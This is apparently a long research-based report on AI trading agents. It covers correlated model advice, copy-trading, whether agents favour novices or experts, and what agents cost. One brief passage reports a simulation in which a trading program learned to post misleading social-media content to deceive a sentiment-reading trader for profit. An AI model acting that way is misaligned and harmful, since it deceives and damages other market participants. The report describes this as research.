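Agents can crowd into a trade without copying each other if they independently reach the same conclusion. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, asked Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek separately each day whether to buy or sell 24 large stocks, mostly technology companies, from February to November 2026. When all three recommended trading the same stock, all three recommended buying it 97.0 percent of the time in calm markets and 95.6 percent after the market had fallen. These figures exclude cases in which any model recommended holding, so overall agreement was lower.

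Models that agree this often are right and wrong together, which makes a second opinion worth little. A standard formula measures how little:

number of independent opinions = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × correlation of errors].

The correlation between the three models in Zhang's data was 0.96, so together they were equivalent to 1.03 independent models. Their majority vote was right 59.9 percent of the time, compared with the 64.9 percent Zhang calculates for independent models.

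Running more copies of one model doesn't solve the problem. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents on the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they answered 67.6 percent of questions correctly, compared with 70.2 percent for a single agent.

Switching to a better model might not help either. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) had seven models trade in 64 invented market situations. They removed the part of each model's behavior that responded to the gap between price and value, then compared the rest. The more capable two models were, the more alike the rest of their behavior was, and coming from the same company made no reliable difference.

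Ross and colleagues then let agents trade in a simulated market. When the agents had accurate information, adding more of them made prices more accurate. But when all the agents read commentary claiming that the asset was worth 25 to 30 percent less than it appeared, many traded the wrong way. With only AI agents trading alongside the market maker, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as when traders bought and sold at random.

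Even when trading agents run on a variety of models, one model can place most of the orders. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) put five agents from each of three model families into a simulated market. When they added explanatory text to a layoff announcement, the share of orders placed by agents running on Mistral, one of the three families, rose from 17.5 to 57.4 percent, and the agents as a whole switched from selling to buying. These were small models in an artificial market, but companies choose how to word their announcements, and an agent's owner may never learn that the wording prompted a trade.

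For the owners, crowding shrinks the profit on good signals, as in the example of the 100 buyers, and concentrates the risk. Agents' mistakes would mostly cancel out across a large group if they were independent, but Ross and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of models combined would still have about half the variance of a single one. When the shared view turns out to be wrong, the owners also try to sell at the same time, each pushing the price down for the next.

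There are signs of this in real markets, although they concern people using chatbots. The University at Buffalo School of Management summary reports that after ChatGPT's release, individuals' orders became more one-sided for shares of the companies where AI could help most. It also reports that individuals normally steady the market by buying after overnight price falls and selling after rises, and that they did this more strongly when ChatGPT was down.

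Hansen and Lee (2025), two Federal Reserve researchers, found the opposite in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. When they repeated classic laboratory experiments on herding, AI agents followed the crowd less than people did and relied mostly on their own private information. The agents did herd when they were instructed to maximize profit and following others was the best way to do it. But thousands of agents reading the same headlines have little private information to rely on, so they could trade alike without following one another. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) finds that nobody has tested which behavior dominates in live markets.

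### Copying the winners

Someone without an edge can try to copy a trader who seems to have one. Polymarket's public ledger makes this easy, but the copier always buys after the original trader.

*Beyond Profit Rankings* (Jia and Sun, 2027) reports an October 2026 test of a system that copied purchases by accounts with good recent records. When one of these accounts bought something, the system placed a fixed order of about $1 within five minutes, unless the price had risen by more than 5 cents. The system ran with simulated money and, for fewer trades, with real money.

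| | Simulated money | Real money |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 283 | 20 |
| Amount spent | $693.46 | $20.36 |
| Result | +$44.18 | −$3.04 |
| Purchases at a higher price than the copied account paid | 201 | 13 |
| Average extra price per share | 1.0 cent | 0.6 cents |

The simulated profit came from a single cryptocurrency bet that made $56.07. Without it, the account would have lost $11.89. The real-money version skipped that bet because of a data check. On the 18 bets that both versions made and closed, each version lost about $3.20.

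Delay explains little of the real-money loss. At the prices Jia and Sun list, a $1 order buys one to three shares, so paying 0.6 cents more per share cost the copier only a cent or two per trade. Fees added about 2 cents, and the average loss was 15 cents. The copied bets were mostly bad. Four of the ten accounts the paper lists had lost money over their whole history in the category where the system followed them.

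Delay would matter more when copying a skilled trader, because the profit on each contract is small. Market makers on Kalshi earned about 1.9 cents a contract on their best type of question, so paying one cent more because of a delay would take about half of that profit. Twenty small trades are too few to establish whether copying usually loses money, but they provide no evidence that a follower earns as much as the original account.

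Finding a skilled trader is also hard. Jia and Sun found that accounts with a profit one week had 2.63 times the odds of a profit the next, but this advantage weakened when they left out accounts that had neither gained nor lost. In their simulations, between 12.5 and 39.4 percent of the accounts identified as skilled had no skill when the statistical tests ignored how related bets win and lose together.

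*Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026) studies memecoins whose price rises by a fixed formula with every purchase, so even a trader who instantly copies another account's purchase pays more than that account did. Copiers earned consistently less than the accounts they copied.

*The Limits of Behavioral Early Warning for Copy-Trading Blow-Ups* (2026) points out that when a copied trader's account collapses, every follower's account collapses at the same moment. Beforehand, followers typically see the trader's return and ranking but not the risks behind them.

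### Opportunities too small for a fund

The best argument for the individual is that large funds have to ignore small opportunities. Suppose a recurring pricing mistake in a few tiny companies is worth $20,000 a year, and trading more would remove the profit. A fund analyst who costs $200,000 a year and can look after ten such opportunities would earn only enough to cover their own pay. For an individual with $100,000, one of them is a 20 percent return. Reading hundreds of small companies' filings to find it was once impractical for one person, but an agent can now do it cheaply.

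Larger trading profits seem to survive in the stocks of small companies. In Lopez-Lira and Tang's data, the gap in next-day returns between good and bad headlines was about 98 basis points for the smallest companies and 17 for the others. Chen and Welch found that most of the profit remaining in published strategies after 2005 was in the smallest stocks.

Trading costs offset much of this, because small companies' shares have wide spreads. Chen and Welch cite earlier research on 204 strategies across stocks of all sizes. After 2005, the average strategy lost 1 basis point a month after costs, or made 4 basis points with the cheapest way of trading. An individual therefore needs an opportunity that isn't already well known.

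Cheap AI agents also turn up more false opportunities. An agent that tests 200 strategies will find some that worked by chance, and the one with the highest return is likely to be among them. Chen and Welch estimate this effect by dividing each strategy's average return by its standard error. If all the strategies were worthless, the variance of these scores would be about 1. Among larger stocks after 2005 it was 1.09, so only about 8 percent of the variation reflected real differences between strategies. The best strategy had earned 66 basis points a month, but its expected return after this correction was 6 basis points.

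Firms can also use agents to pursue small opportunities. Suppose an agent costs a firm $1,000 a year for each opportunity, and the same $200,000 analyst now supervises 500 agents instead of doing the work. Each opportunity then costs the firm $1,400 a year to cover, and any that brings in more than that is worth pursuing. Individuals would have to compete with firms for the $20,000 opportunity, and 500 like it would bring a firm $10 million a year before trading costs.

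There is little public evidence that firms have gone this far. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an institutional system in which 21 agents build portfolios and another acts as chief investment officer, but they all work on the same large pool of money. Longer-run data suggest that the floor can fall. The median published strategy's return across all stocks, including tiny ones, dropped from 48 to 19 basis points a month as trading became cheaper and faster.

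Even with cheap agents, some opportunities will probably remain too small for large firms to pursue, because firms also pay for legal review and risk control. They avoid some markets for other reasons. Large firms avoided Kalshi partly because they couldn't hedge its bets. If a small operator's agent can find an opportunity by searching public data, a firm's agents can find it too. Opportunities that depend on local knowledge, or on an account that a firm can't open, should last longer.

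### Who loses when an edge decays

Latecomers lose out because a strategy with a decaying edge earns most of its profit early. Suppose a strategy starts by adding 10 percentage points a year to returns, and this edge halves every 18 months, as in Meng and Chen's model. It adds about 22 points in total, half of them in the first 18 months. Someone who starts three years late gets only 2.5 points a year at first. On a $10,000 account, that is $250 a year, which doesn't cover a $360 data subscription. If the edge halved every 58 months instead, the same latecomer would start at 6.5 points a year.

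Someone who adopts a strategy late may not notice in time that competition has worn away its profits, because its past record still includes the profitable years. A customer who asks an agent to test ideas on historical prices will tend to find strategies that used to work.

Operators who have only the shared model are in a similar position, even if they start on the first day. Their agents receive the signal at the same time as everyone else's, so they depend on getting their orders in early, which trading firms do best. Better-informed traders may also profit from knowing what the crowd will do. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a simulation in which a trading program that could post on a social media feed learned to mislead another trader that relied on the feed's sentiment, raising the program's profit by about 50 percent.

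A firm can reduce its exposure by adding private data or, as *The Self Driving Portfolio* recommends, by combining several model families with programs that don't use a language model. An individual can combine models too, but Zhang's results suggest that three subscriptions may give largely the same opinion.

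## Does an AI agent help the novice or the expert more?

When millions of people run agents on the same few models, the reason some do better than others must lie outside the model, and it might be the owner's skill. An agent that replaces skill, a substitute in economic terms, helps novices most and narrows the gap between them and experts, while an agent that makes skill more valuable, a complement, widens it.

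Suppose a novice's work is worth $40 a day and an expert's is worth $80. If both get an assistant that can do work worth $70 a day by itself, the novice rises to $70, the expert stays at $80, and the gap shrinks from $40 to $10. Now suppose they instead get an agent that carries out its owner's plans, which lets the expert run five jobs at once and the novice two. The expert's work is then worth $400 a day and the novice's $80. Both are better off, but the expert's work is now worth five times as much as the novice's, up from twice as much.

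Most tools do some of both. The early studies, which looked at chat assistants, mostly found substitution.

### Assistants that already had the answer

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer-support workers while their employer introduced a chat assistant in stages, and compared those who had it with those who didn't yet. With the assistant, workers solved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers became both faster and better. The most skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. An earlier version (2023) put the gain for novices and low-skilled workers at 34 percent and suggested that they gained because the model had learned the best workers' methods and passed them on.

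Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* found a similar pattern in writing. The study gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks from their own occupations and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40 percent less time, and graders scored their work 18 percent higher. The gap between strong and weak writers also shrank, according to the published abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang on the productivity effects of LLMs* (2023). A summary of the working paper, *Experimental Evidence*, adds that ChatGPT mostly replaced effort and did little to complement skill, and that people spent less time on rough drafts and more on ideas and editing.

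Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined three company experiments and found that programmers with autocomplete tools, which suggest the next lines of code, completed 26 percent more tasks, with a margin of error from about 6 to 46 percent. The less experienced again gained more. *Who the Agent Rewards* (2026), an unsigned overview, describes a trial with 758 consultants in which GPT-4 improved the work of below-average consultants by 43 percent and that of above-average ones by 17 percent. On one task chosen to be just beyond the model's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those who did not.

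A newer trial, described in *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found that an AI assistant can narrow the gap between workers partly by making the best ones worse. The Chinese retailer Alibaba gave the assistant to randomly chosen support staff. It suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, which staff could use, edit or ignore. Chats got shorter and ratings rose, although customers returned with the same problem about as often as before. Staff with low ratings before the trial improved most. Among the top fifth, ratings fell and more customers returned with the same problem.

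Alibaba assigned the tool at random, so the fall can't simply be top performers drifting back toward the average, which would also have happened to those without the tool. Ni and colleagues suspect that the tool disrupted their routine. Staff handle several chats at once, and top performers who used the tool spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly.

In all of these tasks, the employer or experimenter had chosen the job. The model already had a good answer for most of them, so a novice only needed to pass it on.

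### The same advice, used differently

People who run a business have to decide for themselves what to work on. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, from fast-food stalls to poultry farms. A random half could message an adviser built on GPT-4 over WhatsApp as often as they liked. The others got written business guides, which almost nobody seems to have used.

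The adviser had no detectable effect on average sales and profits. But owners whose businesses had been doing better than the median before the trial gained about 15 percent, while the rest lost about 8 percent. The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the loss at nearly 10 percent. The loss is more certain than the gain because a few very successful businesses make the stronger group's figures noisy.

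Otis and colleagues then looked for where the two groups began to differ. Both sent similar numbers of messages on similar topics. A program trained to distinguish strong performers from weak ones did no better than guessing, whether it used the owners' messages or the adviser's replies. The average owner received about two dozen suggestions, and both groups acted on some of them.

Weaker and stronger performers acted on different advice. Weaker performers were about 12 percentage points more likely to report advertising or cutting prices than similar owners without the adviser, 39 percent of whom did so. Stronger performers described changes specific to their business, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

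A discount can reduce a shop's profit even if it raises sales. A shop that buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100 earns 20. After a 10 percent discount it earns 10, so it has to sell twice as many to make the same profit. An owner who knows how customers respond to prices can tell whether that is likely, but the adviser could not, because its only information about the shop was what the owner typed.

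The analysis of the messages was exploratory, and the owners reported their own sales and profits. The adviser also ran on a 2023 model, and a current one might request the shop's margins before recommending a discount, which would shift some of the judgment from the owner to the software. Still, the Kenyan result fits the experiment in which AI summaries of earnings calls helped knowledgeable investors more than others. In Kenya, the weaker group also ended up worse off than with no AI.

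### Handing over the whole job

An agent takes over more of the work than an adviser does. A coding agent reads the files, writes the program, runs it and fixes what fails, often from a single instruction. Companies that sell these agents keep detailed records, so the best evidence on who uses agents well comes from programming.

Suproteem Sarkar, a researcher at the University of Chicago, studied customers of Cursor, a programming tool that added an agent in November 2024. *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, a summary of the study in the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, reports that teams finished 39 percent more code changes per week after the agent became the default. That estimate compares 24 organizations with only 8 others.

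Sarkar's data on individuals cover many more people. Developers accepted the agent's code 6 percent more often for every 6.6 years of extra work experience. More experienced developers were also more likely to ask for a plan before any code. With autocomplete, less experienced people had accepted more suggestions. According to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025), Sarkar sees a shift from typing code to "the semantic activity of instructing and evaluating agents".

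Acceptance rates are an imperfect measure of success because less demanding people accept more code. Designers accepted the agent's code 14 percent more often than engineers did, though they are unlikely to be better at programming. Experienced developers are probably harder to please, so their higher acceptance rate compared with less experienced developers may understate their advantage.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures outcomes more directly. The company analyzed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. A model used each transcript to rate the user's command of the task on a five-point scale. An accountant who has never programmed but knows exactly which rules the accounts must follow counts as an expert on an accounting script, and a senior engineer counts as a beginner in an unfamiliar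 programming language.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's actions per instruction | 5 | 12 |
| Words the agent wrote per instruction | 600 | 3,200 |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% |

Verified success means the user got what they wanted and firm evidence, such as a passed test, showed it. Across all sessions, novices reached it 15 percent of the time and users at intermediate level or above 28 to 33 percent. Most of the benefit of expertise therefore came from a working knowledge of the subject, and deep mastery added little.

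The differences in the first two rows arise partly because experts tend to bring bigger jobs. When Anthropic compared similar tasks, each step up the scale added 9 percent to the number of actions and 13 percent to the number of words. Over four steps, an expert's instruction would produce about 1.6 times as many words as a novice's, rather than five times as many.

The causation may also be reversed. The model rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could have made its user look like a novice. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject, though it is not obvious which answer would suit it best.

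More experienced users do not always delegate more to AI. Using a separate sample of chatbot conversations, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 4 percentage points more often than newer users with similar tasks, models and countries, yet they delegated less and went back and forth with the chatbot more. Some of their lead is survivorship, since people who got nothing out of the chatbot had probably stopped using it. Among 448 Microsoft developers in a survey cited by *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), those with more AI experience were willing to give an agent more freedom, but so were those with more tolerance for risk. The survey measured willingness rather than behavior.

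Randomized trials would separate skill from these other differences, but they have become hard to run. In early 2025, METR, a research group that tests AI systems, ran one with 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well. *Who the Agent Rewards* recounts that the programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI but believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. That result predates current agents, and METR had trouble with its follow-up because many developers now refuse to work without AI. METR (2026) is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay.

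The early trials and the newer records also disagree partly because people outside a trial choose whether to use AI. Imas, in *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, notes that trials tend to narrow gaps between people when they direct everyone to use AI and train them to do it. Outside a trial, use is very uneven. Wharton's *From Asking to Doing* reports that fewer than 1 percent of everyday consumers use agents such as OpenAI's Codex, compared with 17 percent of people inside companies.

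### What the expert adds

Someone still has to decide what an agent should do. In the Claude Code sessions, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80 percent of the decisions about how to do it. A good agent will carry out a bad plan competently. The Kenyan shop owners who cut their prices may have carried out the discount well, even if it was a bad plan.

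Once the goal is settled, an expert can describe it precisely. The accountant in Anthropic's example tells the agent which rules to enforce, while a novice may ask for "a script that checks the accounts" and get one that checks the wrong things. In the memecoin contest, owners who gave their trading agents numeric instructions also did better than average.

The expert's largest advantage is probably recognizing a wrong result. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) examined 6,819 agent-written changes that software projects had accepted. Core developers, who know a project well, suggested alternative solutions and considered whether the code would be easy to maintain. Occasional contributors were more likely to accept a change before the checks on it were complete. In *The role of developer skills in agentic coding*, a programmer with more than 20 years' experience describes code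 that works now but will be hard to change later, a problem that may not show for weeks or months.

Experts also know when to stop using an agent and when not to use one at all. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), which draws on 13 field observations and 99 survey answers, experienced developers gave agents only a few tasks at a time and kept complex work and core business logic for themselves. When Claude Code sessions ran into trouble, novices abandoned 19 percent of them without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else.

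These advantages fit into a simple sum:

time with an agent = time to specify the job + time to check the result + chance of missing an error × time to repair it.

Suppose a job takes an expert 2 hours alone and a novice 10. With an agent, the expert spends 10 minutes writing instructions and 20 minutes checking the work, and misses a serious error 5 percent of the time. The novice spends one hour writing instructions and two hours checking, and misses a serious error 40 percent of the time. Repairing a missed error takes either of them 10 hours. A more reliable agent asks better questions and tests its own work, which cuts the expert's checking to 10 minutes and the chance of a missed error to 1 percent. The novice now spends 20 minutes on instructions and 20 on checking, and misses an error 5 percent of the time.

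| | Alone | With a fallible agent | With a more reliable agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2 hours | 1 hour | 26 minutes |
| Novice | 10 hours | 7 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Novice's time ÷ expert's | 5 | 7 | 2.7 |

The fallible agent saves the novice more hours than the expert, but it raises the ratio of the novice's hours to the expert's. The reliable agent cuts the original ratio nearly in half. These numbers are invented, but the model in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) also assumes that stronger developers spend less effort on checking and are left with fewer errors, and that a more capable agent reduces both for everyone.

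An agent's work is harder to check in investing than in programming. A programmer can run a test and learn within seconds whether the code works, but an investor's profit or loss may be mostly luck. In Wang's tests, it would have taken decades of trading to show that an agent had a real edge. Investing expertise may therefore help people set an agent's limits and avoid bad plans more than it helps them judge individual trades.

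### As agents improve

If better agents need less direction and less checking, the expert's advantage should shrink. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* finds signs of this in a narrow field, statistical programming. It tested six models on 40 tasks. The models succeeded 84 percent of the time as chatbots, which wrote code without running it, and 97 percent of the time as agents, which could run and revise their code. Adding a worked example to the instructions made less difference to the agents than to the chatbots, so a user who writes poor instructions is at less of a disadvantage with an agent. The choice of model also mattered less with agents.

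The range of such tasks is growing quickly in paid work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic published a score of 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2 model, about twice the score of the next models in the company's table.

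That is a large rise in what a person with no professional skill can get from an agent, but someone still has to tell the good work from the bad. Out of 100 projects, about 41 would now meet the professional standard and 59 would not. A client who can judge the work keeps the 41 and has the rest redone. A client who can't must either accept all 100 or pay a professional to review them. When agents succeeded 2.5 percent of the time, the ability to judge their work was worth little because there was almost nothing to keep. It will be worth little again if they succeed nearly every time. Expertise in checking may therefore be most valuable at success rates between these extremes, which is about where agents doing freelance work are now.

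In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI published the results of testing six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. Graded against the staff standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

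The two results are easier to reconcile given how much of each job is specified in advance. A freelance client usually describes what to deliver, and so has already done much of the choosing and specifying. In Epoch's research, deciding which findings matter is a large part of the job. Most of the weaknesses Epoch found are in skills that Sarkar's experienced developers and the stronger Kenyan entrepreneurs seem to have supplied themselves. An agent that prefers its own work to something better also can't yet take over the checking, at least where no outside test exists.

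### If anyone can direct an agent well

If agents learned to choose, specify and check, novices would catch up with experts, but many would fail to win the customers they hoped for. A beginner can now use an agent to produce a design that a client would once have bought from a professional. If using the agent takes no skill, the client can do it without the beginner. The gain then goes to the client, who gets a cheaper design, and to whoever sells the model.

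AI has so far helped newcomers in online freelancing, according to a 2026 study of 2.26 million contracts on the marketplace Upwork by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles. Credentials and reputation now count for less when clients choose whom to hire. UX Tigers, a design commentary site that describes the study, speculates that the next generation of AI will reverse this and favor the most talented again.

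Upwork contracts are mostly short jobs, and clients may be able to judge a page of text or a logo for themselves. Reputation should hold its value better for work they can't judge, such as tax advice or managing their savings. It may even become more valuable there, because an agent can make poor advice look as polished as good advice.

An agent is more valuable to someone who already has customers, whatever the owner's skill. If two bookkeepers have equally good agents that save two hours a month on each client's accounts, one with 60 clients saves 120 hours a month, while a newcomer with two clients saves four. To close the gap, the newcomer has to win clients from the established bookkeeper, who can afford to cut prices or use the saved hours to serve more people.

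Private records work in a similar way. A retailer with ten years of sales data can have its agent check whether past discounts raised profits. A stall owner who asks the same agent the same question just as skillfully, but has no records, gets only general advice, as the Kenyan entrepreneurs did.

In the markets, equal skill would be worth less still, because prices soon reflect any analysis that everyone's agent can produce.

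## Does a bigger budget buy a better agent and a better result?

Equally skilled operators can spend very different amounts on their agents. Every agent needs a model, which its operator pays for by subscription or by the token. An operator can also buy data, computing power to run many agents at once, fast connections to exchanges, and staff to build and check the system. An individual usually pays for the model and perhaps some data, while a trading firm may pay for all of these.

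### An individual's bill

Anthropic's basic Claude subscription, Pro, costs $20 a month (*What is the Pro plan?*), and its Max plan offers five times the usage for $100 (*What is the Max plan?*). Max subscribers can also use up to half their weekly allowance on Claude Fable, the company's strongest generally available model, while Pro subscribers have to buy extra credits for it, according to Anthropic's comparison of plans.

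OpenAI sells speed in the same way. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists plans at $100, $200 and $500 a month. Only the $500 plan includes the fastest mode, which uses up the allowance eight times as quickly as normal speed.

People who build their own agents usually pay by the token. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra and a quarter of those prices for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra's fastest mode costs three times the standard rate, rising to six times in March 2027, while eligible work that can wait eight hours costs 40 percent less. From March, an operator using the fastest mode will pay ten times as much for the same model as one whose eligible work can wait.

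How often an agent makes decisions affects its cost more than most of these differences. Suppose it reads 20,000 tokens and writes 1,000 for each decision, which costs 20 cents with Astra. One decision every trading day costs about $50 a year. One every five minutes while the American stock market is open costs $3,900 a year, or $11,700 in the fastest mode at today's price. Text that the model has recently read costs 95 percent less to read again, so a well-designed agent would cost less.

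### A firm's bill

According to the Roosevelt Institute, The Wall Street Journal described a prediction-market firm that spent more than $200,000 a year on data feeds, AI coding agents and servers. Salaries would be an additional cost.

Data can also suddenly become more expensive. Until May 2026, anyone could study detailed records of Kalshi's trades through Dune, the exchange's data partner. On May 13 the sports business site Sportico used those records to report that individuals had lost $117 million in 2026 on parlays, bets that pay only if several events all happen. Two days later Dune closed the public tables, and it now charges $40,000 for the data. Dune says it had planned the change before the article appeared.

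Kalshi still offers the raw records through its public interface, but there are too many for programs on an ordinary computer to handle. The $40,000 therefore pays more for convenience than for exclusive access. An individual's coding agent might be able to download the records in pieces, which would make this one of the few professional costs a cheap agent can remove.

Fast connections are worth paying for only if they make a firm one of the fastest high-frequency traders, so most operators have no reason to buy them.

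### How large an account has to be

An operator breaks even when the edge earns back the yearly cost:

account size = yearly cost ÷ edge.

| Setup | Yearly cost | Account needed with a 2% edge | Account needed with a 0.5% edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 subscription | $240 | $12,000 | $48,000 |
| $20 subscription and Robinhood's $30 data service | $600 | $30,000 | $120,000 |
| $100 subscription and the same data | $1,560 | $78,000 | $312,000 |
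| $300 a month of tools and data | $3,600 | $180,000 | $720,000 |
| $500 subscription and the same data | $6,360 | $318,000 | $1.3 million |
| Kalshi data, if bought every year | $40,000 | $2 million | $8 million |
| The firm in the Wall Street Journal | $200,000 | $10 million | $40 million |

Many people already pay for a chatbot for other reasons, so their trading has to cover only the extra cost. But the table assumes that the operator has an edge. Without one, no account is large enough to cover the cost, and most of the trading agents that researchers have tested in public had no edge.

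Someone who already has a working agent must decide whether to spend more on it. To break even, an upgrade must raise the yearly return by its extra yearly cost divided by the account size. Moving from a $20 plan to a $500 plan costs $480 more a month, or $5,760 a year. That requires an extra 11.5 percentage points of yearly return on a $50,000 account, but only 0.06 points on a $10 million account. A large operator can therefore profit from small improvements that would lose money for a small one, even if both gain the same percentage.

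The advantage of size ends when a strategy reaches its capacity. If an opportunity can absorb only $5 million, a 2 percent edge brings in $100,000, which covers half the firm's bill. An individual who found the same edge with a $600 setup would need to invest only $30,000 to break even.

On the prediction market Kalshi, market makers earned 1.9 cents a contract on their best type of question. At that rate, a $600 setup pays for itself after about 32,000 contracts and a $200,000 one after 10.5 million. A firm could realistically reach the larger number, because Kalshi's American volume was $6.2 billion in May 2026 alone. According to the Roosevelt Institute, orders of at least $200 made up 6.3 percent of takers' orders on Kalshi and brought in 63.2 percent of the revenue. Large orders bring in more partly because they stake more, so this is not evidence that people who bet more also choose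 better.

### Falling prices, rising bills

The price of a given level of ability is falling quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected the cost of running models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. For the strongest models, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten every year. At that pace, a job that costs $100 today would cost $10 to $20 in a year and $1 to $4 in two.

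The newest price lists fit this pattern. In September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Ten weeks later, Fable 5.2 cost 20 percent less per token and scored 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, compared with 17.9 percent for Fable 5.1.

Tests may exaggerate how much the price of a given level of ability has fallen. Companies often make cheap models by training them to imitate larger ones, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* warns that these models do disproportionately well on tests and seem to break down more easily elsewhere. A small operator who switches to a cheap model with the same score may therefore get a less reliable agent.

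Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the progress on advanced tests has been possible only with models that cost more to run. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, gave agents much larger computing budgets than tests usually allow and found that the newest models gained most. Success rates rose by up to 25 percent, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*.

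It is disputed whether AI work is also getting more expensive for each hour of human labor it replaces. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) started from a METR chart that plots spending against the length of programming task an agent can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks and $120, the hourly cost of a human engineer, on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's older o3 model cost $350 an hour at its limit. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially.

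The calculation probably overstates the cost. It divides the spending limit an agent needs to reach a certain task length by that length, but most tasks the agent completes use far less than the limit. Among successful attempts in METR's data, the typical cost near each model's limit was around 3 percent of the human cost, and it had not risen as models improved. Ord also noted that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and might be several times too high. Agents' bills seem to be growing mainly because agents take on longer jobs. An operator with a fixed monthly budget will still be able to afford fewer of the jobs that the best agents can do.

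### What the most expensive agent adds

Several 2026 tests report both the score and the cost of each task, so readers can see how much the last dollars spent raise the score.

| Test | Strongest model | Cheaper rival |
|---|---|---|
| Long AI research tasks | Claude Opus 4.7: 0.790 at $89.90 | GPT-5.5: 0.772 at $16.50 |
| Physics engineering, one of two kinds of task | GPT-6 Astra: 0.417 at $32.98 | GPT-6.1 Sol: 0.399 at $4.59 |

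In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), the top score was 2 percent higher than a cheaper model's and cost more than five times as much. In *PhysDesignBench* (2026), it was 5 percent higher and cost seven times as much. For ordinary work, most people would choose the cheaper model. In a contest where only the best bid wins, a firm might reasonably pay more for the higher score.

Price is also a poor guide to quality. In *SkillsBench* (2026), the highest-scoring combination of model and software completed 67.3 percent of tasks at $1.67 an attempt, while one built on Claude Opus 4.8 completed 54.1 percent at $14.02. In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which tested how well agents learn in unfamiliar environments, the Chinese model Kimi K3 did better than Claude Sonnet 5 for less money. Kimi K3 costs more per token but needed fewer tokens. The software around the model also made a large difference. Kimi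 K3 read 56 percent fewer tokens and scored higher with one setup than with another. An individual who chooses carefully can save more than a careless firm gains by buying the most expensive option, although a firm can also afford to test every combination.

The gaps are wider at the bottom of the market. In *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a test of 180 tasks that involve navigating and acting in a virtual world, models that cost about $1 a task succeeded 16 to 24 percent of the time. A mid-priced model that cost $5.13 a task succeeded about 27 percent of the time, only 3 points more than the best of the cheap models. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 85.6 percent of the time. On hard tasks, a somewhat larger budget may barely improve results unless it covers a model that can do the job.

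Failed attempts account for much of the cost of running agents. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tested models on long computer tasks and found that 83 to 99 percent of the spending on each model went to tasks it never solved. With GPT-6 Astra, a solved task cost an average of $101 and an unsolved one $664. Including failures, the cost per solved task was $838 with Astra and $19 with the cheapest model by this measure, Hunyuan hy4 from the Chinese company Tencent. An operator who can recognize a hopeless attempt and stop it would avoid most of this cost, so expertise substitutes for money here too.

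### Paying for many attempts

A large budget can also pay for repetition. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

An agent that succeeds in 30 percent of attempts would succeed at least once in five independent attempts 83 percent of the time, and at least once in ten 97 percent of the time. Attempts by the same model tend to fail for the same reasons, so the real gain is smaller.

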